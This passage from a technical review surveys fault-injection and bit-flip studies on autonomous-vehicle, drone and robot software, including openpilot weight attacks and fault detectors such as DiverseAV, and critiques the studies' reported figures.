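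1. Drive each scenario without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. For one frame and one possible fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value and cut the links that normally determine it.
3. Calculate the most likely speed, position and direction of the car one step later.
4. Calculate the new stopping distance. If δ was positive and is now zero or negative, add the fault to a list.
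5. Inject the listed faults in the simulator, one per run.

Cutting the links in step 2 separates cause from correlation. In normal driving, the driving software applies full throttle mainly when the road is clear, so a model that only learned which values occur together might associate full throttle with safety. With the links cut, the model calculates what full throttle would do with the pedestrian still in the road.

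### The yield of the search

The team tried the method on three Apollo scenarios with 2,400 frames each. A fault could corrupt a variable for one frame in any of 41 ways, such as setting the brake to its maximum or making an obstacle disappear. The model selected 561 faults, and 460 of them (82%) were hazardous in the simulator, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

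The paper reports a speed-up of 3,690 by comparing four hours of searching with 615 days of exhaustive simulation. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, and the four hours exclude the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. Correcting for both gives 1,845 days against 58 hours, a speed-up of about 760. Including the runs used to train the model would reduce it further, though the method would still be far faster than exhaustive simulation.

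As with ISimDL, the 82% is a failure rate for targeted faults, not random ones. The confirmed hazards make up about one in 640 of the 295,200 combinations of frame and fault in the three scenarios. That share is a minimum, because the team did not check how many hazards the model had missed. The model predicts only one step ahead, so it could miss faults whose effects build up slowly.

Experiments that set a variable to its maximum also don't measure how often a hardware fault would do that. Many flipped bits crash the program or change a command only slightly. Estimating a real hazard rate would require measured fault rates, as in the beam studies.

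### Comparing two drivers

Random GPU faults did cause collisions in later experiments with a simpler stack and more dangerous traffic. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (2022), Jha, Cui and colleagues tested a network that drives mainly from three cameras. In their scenarios, the car ahead braked hard, another car cut in, or two cars collided in front.

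| Fault | Runs in which it took effect | Crashes or hangs of the software | Collisions | More than 2 m off course, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU instruction | 1,500 | 125 | 2 | 4 |
| Every use of one type of GPU instruction | 1,539 | 247 | 17 | 14 |
| One CPU instruction | 1,068 | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Every use of one type of CPU instruction | 1,179 | 860 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows show results for simulated permanent faults. In the GPU, these caused collisions about eight times as often as transient ones, probably because new sensor data can't correct an error that returns in every frame. The team tested every type of instruction equally often, regardless of how likely its circuit is to fail, so the percentages are not real-world rates.

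These runs also tested DiverseAV, a method for detecting faults. Two copies of the driving program share one processor and take turns receiving camera frames. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so without a fault the copies give similar commands. The frames still differ in many bits, so a permanent fault usually affects the two copies differently. The system raises an alarm if their commands differ by more than they did in fault-free driving. A transient fault normally affects only one copy, so the other may also have limited the damage reported in the table.

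The team compared this design with two complete copies on separate processors and with a single copy checked against its own previous commands.

| Method | Alarms that were followed by danger | Dangerous runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, alternate frames | 87% | 87% |
| Two copies, all frames, twice the processors | 18% | 84% |
| One copy, compared over time | 17% | 52% |

Full duplication gave many false alarms because it reacted to small differences that did not endanger the car. The comparison is not exact, since the fully duplicated system had a separate set of 1,500 runs. The 87% detection rate in the first row is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 94%, because the earlier table has only 37 dangerous runs.

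### Two flipped bits in a commercial driving network

The faults above were in computations or in variables passed between stages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, instead flipped two bits in the stored weights of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Its network predicts the car's path, and the corrupted weights stay in use for the rest of the drive.

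The method first ranked the FP32 weights by (gradient × weight)² and kept the top 100. It then flipped candidate bits one at a time, kept the flip that moved the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, and repeated the search for the second bit. A separate program chose when to inject the fault. For a fault that accelerates the car, it waited until the car was closing in on the one ahead and the gap was below a limit such as 2.5 seconds. Each drive began at 35 mph with a gap of 50 metres, or 3.2 seconds. At that speed, a 2.5-second gap is about 39 metres.

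| Bits | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when. Good timing mainly made the danger arrive sooner, on average 3.6 seconds after the fault instead of 6.5. In a newer version of openpilot with FP16 weights, bit flips chosen by search caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs and no side collisions, but the team tested only acceleration faults in two scenarios.

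The random row understates the danger of random flips because the team flipped only sign bits in all its comparison runs. Two uniformly random flips in an FP32 weight would hit the top exponent bit about 6% of the time. The search could choose exponent bits, so part of its advantage comes from the kind of bit it flipped rather than from finding the right weight.

The team chose double flips to get past ECC's correction, but ECC normally detects two flips in the same word and corrects them if they are in different words. The collision rates therefore apply to memory without ECC, or to an attacker who can get around it.

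### Drones and robots

Drones can carry less backup hardware, since extra weight shortens their flights. In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) flipped one bit in one instruction per simulated flight. The drone's software used mostly conventional algorithms to map obstacles, plan a path and follow it. The table shows the percentage of successful flights.

| Surroundings | No fault | One bit flip | Bit flip with detection |
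|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Farm | 100 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Few obstacles | 95 | 88.3 | 95 |
| Many obstacles | 85 | 75.3 | 84.7 |

Faults in planning and control did more harm than most faults in perception. If a fault erased one small cube from the obstacle map, the neighbouring cubes still showed the obstacle, but a wrong waypoint sent the drone in the wrong direction. Some successful flights also took up to 93% longer.

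The detector in the last column is a small neural network that has learned how the values passed between stages normally change together. When they change in an unusual way, the drone recomputes its control command, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. This method, like others that recompute, is less reliable against permanent faults.

In robot experiments, too, faults did more harm in the control of movement than in perception. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), completely corrupting the reported position of a robot arm left its success rate at 97%, apparently because the arm was visible in the network's camera images, but position errors of 2 cm in the controller's own estimate reduced success from 96% to 47%. These experiments used noisy values rather than bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) corrupted the stored weights of robot networks and found that damage was concentrated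 in the part that generates movements.

*CREATE* (2026) seems to contradict this pattern. In its robots, the controller tolerated bit errors much better than the planner, and its success rate fell noticeably only at a bit error rate of about 10^−4. The paper attributes this to the controller running more often. A new command soon replaces a wrong one, whereas a wrong plan can misdirect many commands. A stage's name is therefore a poor guide to its vulnerability, which depends more on how long its output stays in use and whether a later stage can correct it.

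### What the simulated road leaves out

DriveFI's stopping-distance model ignores skidding, slopes and weather. Its scenarios also had no vehicle behind the car, so a fault that caused needless emergency braking could not lead to a rear-end collision. This may be one reason why the search never selected more than half of the 41 fault types.

Ordinary simulation also misses delays in the car's own computer. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran the driving software on real embedded hardware connected to a simulated road. When 10% of camera frames arrived too late to use, the car completed 94% of car-following drives but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. Bit flips in the same system did the most harm in control and the least in perception, which agrees with the drone results.

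Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write new fault tests, which reduced the estimated preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. With the generated tests, the manoeuvres ranked in the same order at high rates of lost frames, but overtaking succeeded 62% of the time instead of 55%. The generated tests are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating failure rates.

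Many of these studies count a software crash as safe, on the assumption that a backup system will take over. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) gives a reason to test that assumption. It describes experiments that disturbed the supply voltage of a real drone flight controller while it handled a battery emergency. The drone should have landed immediately, but the most common result of a successful fault was no response. The controller ran conventional code, and the experimenters timed the faults deliberately, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures happen by chance. But in the 2022 driving experiments, 73% of permanent CPU faults crashed or hung the software, and the car's safety would then have depended on a backup system that the team assumed but did not test.
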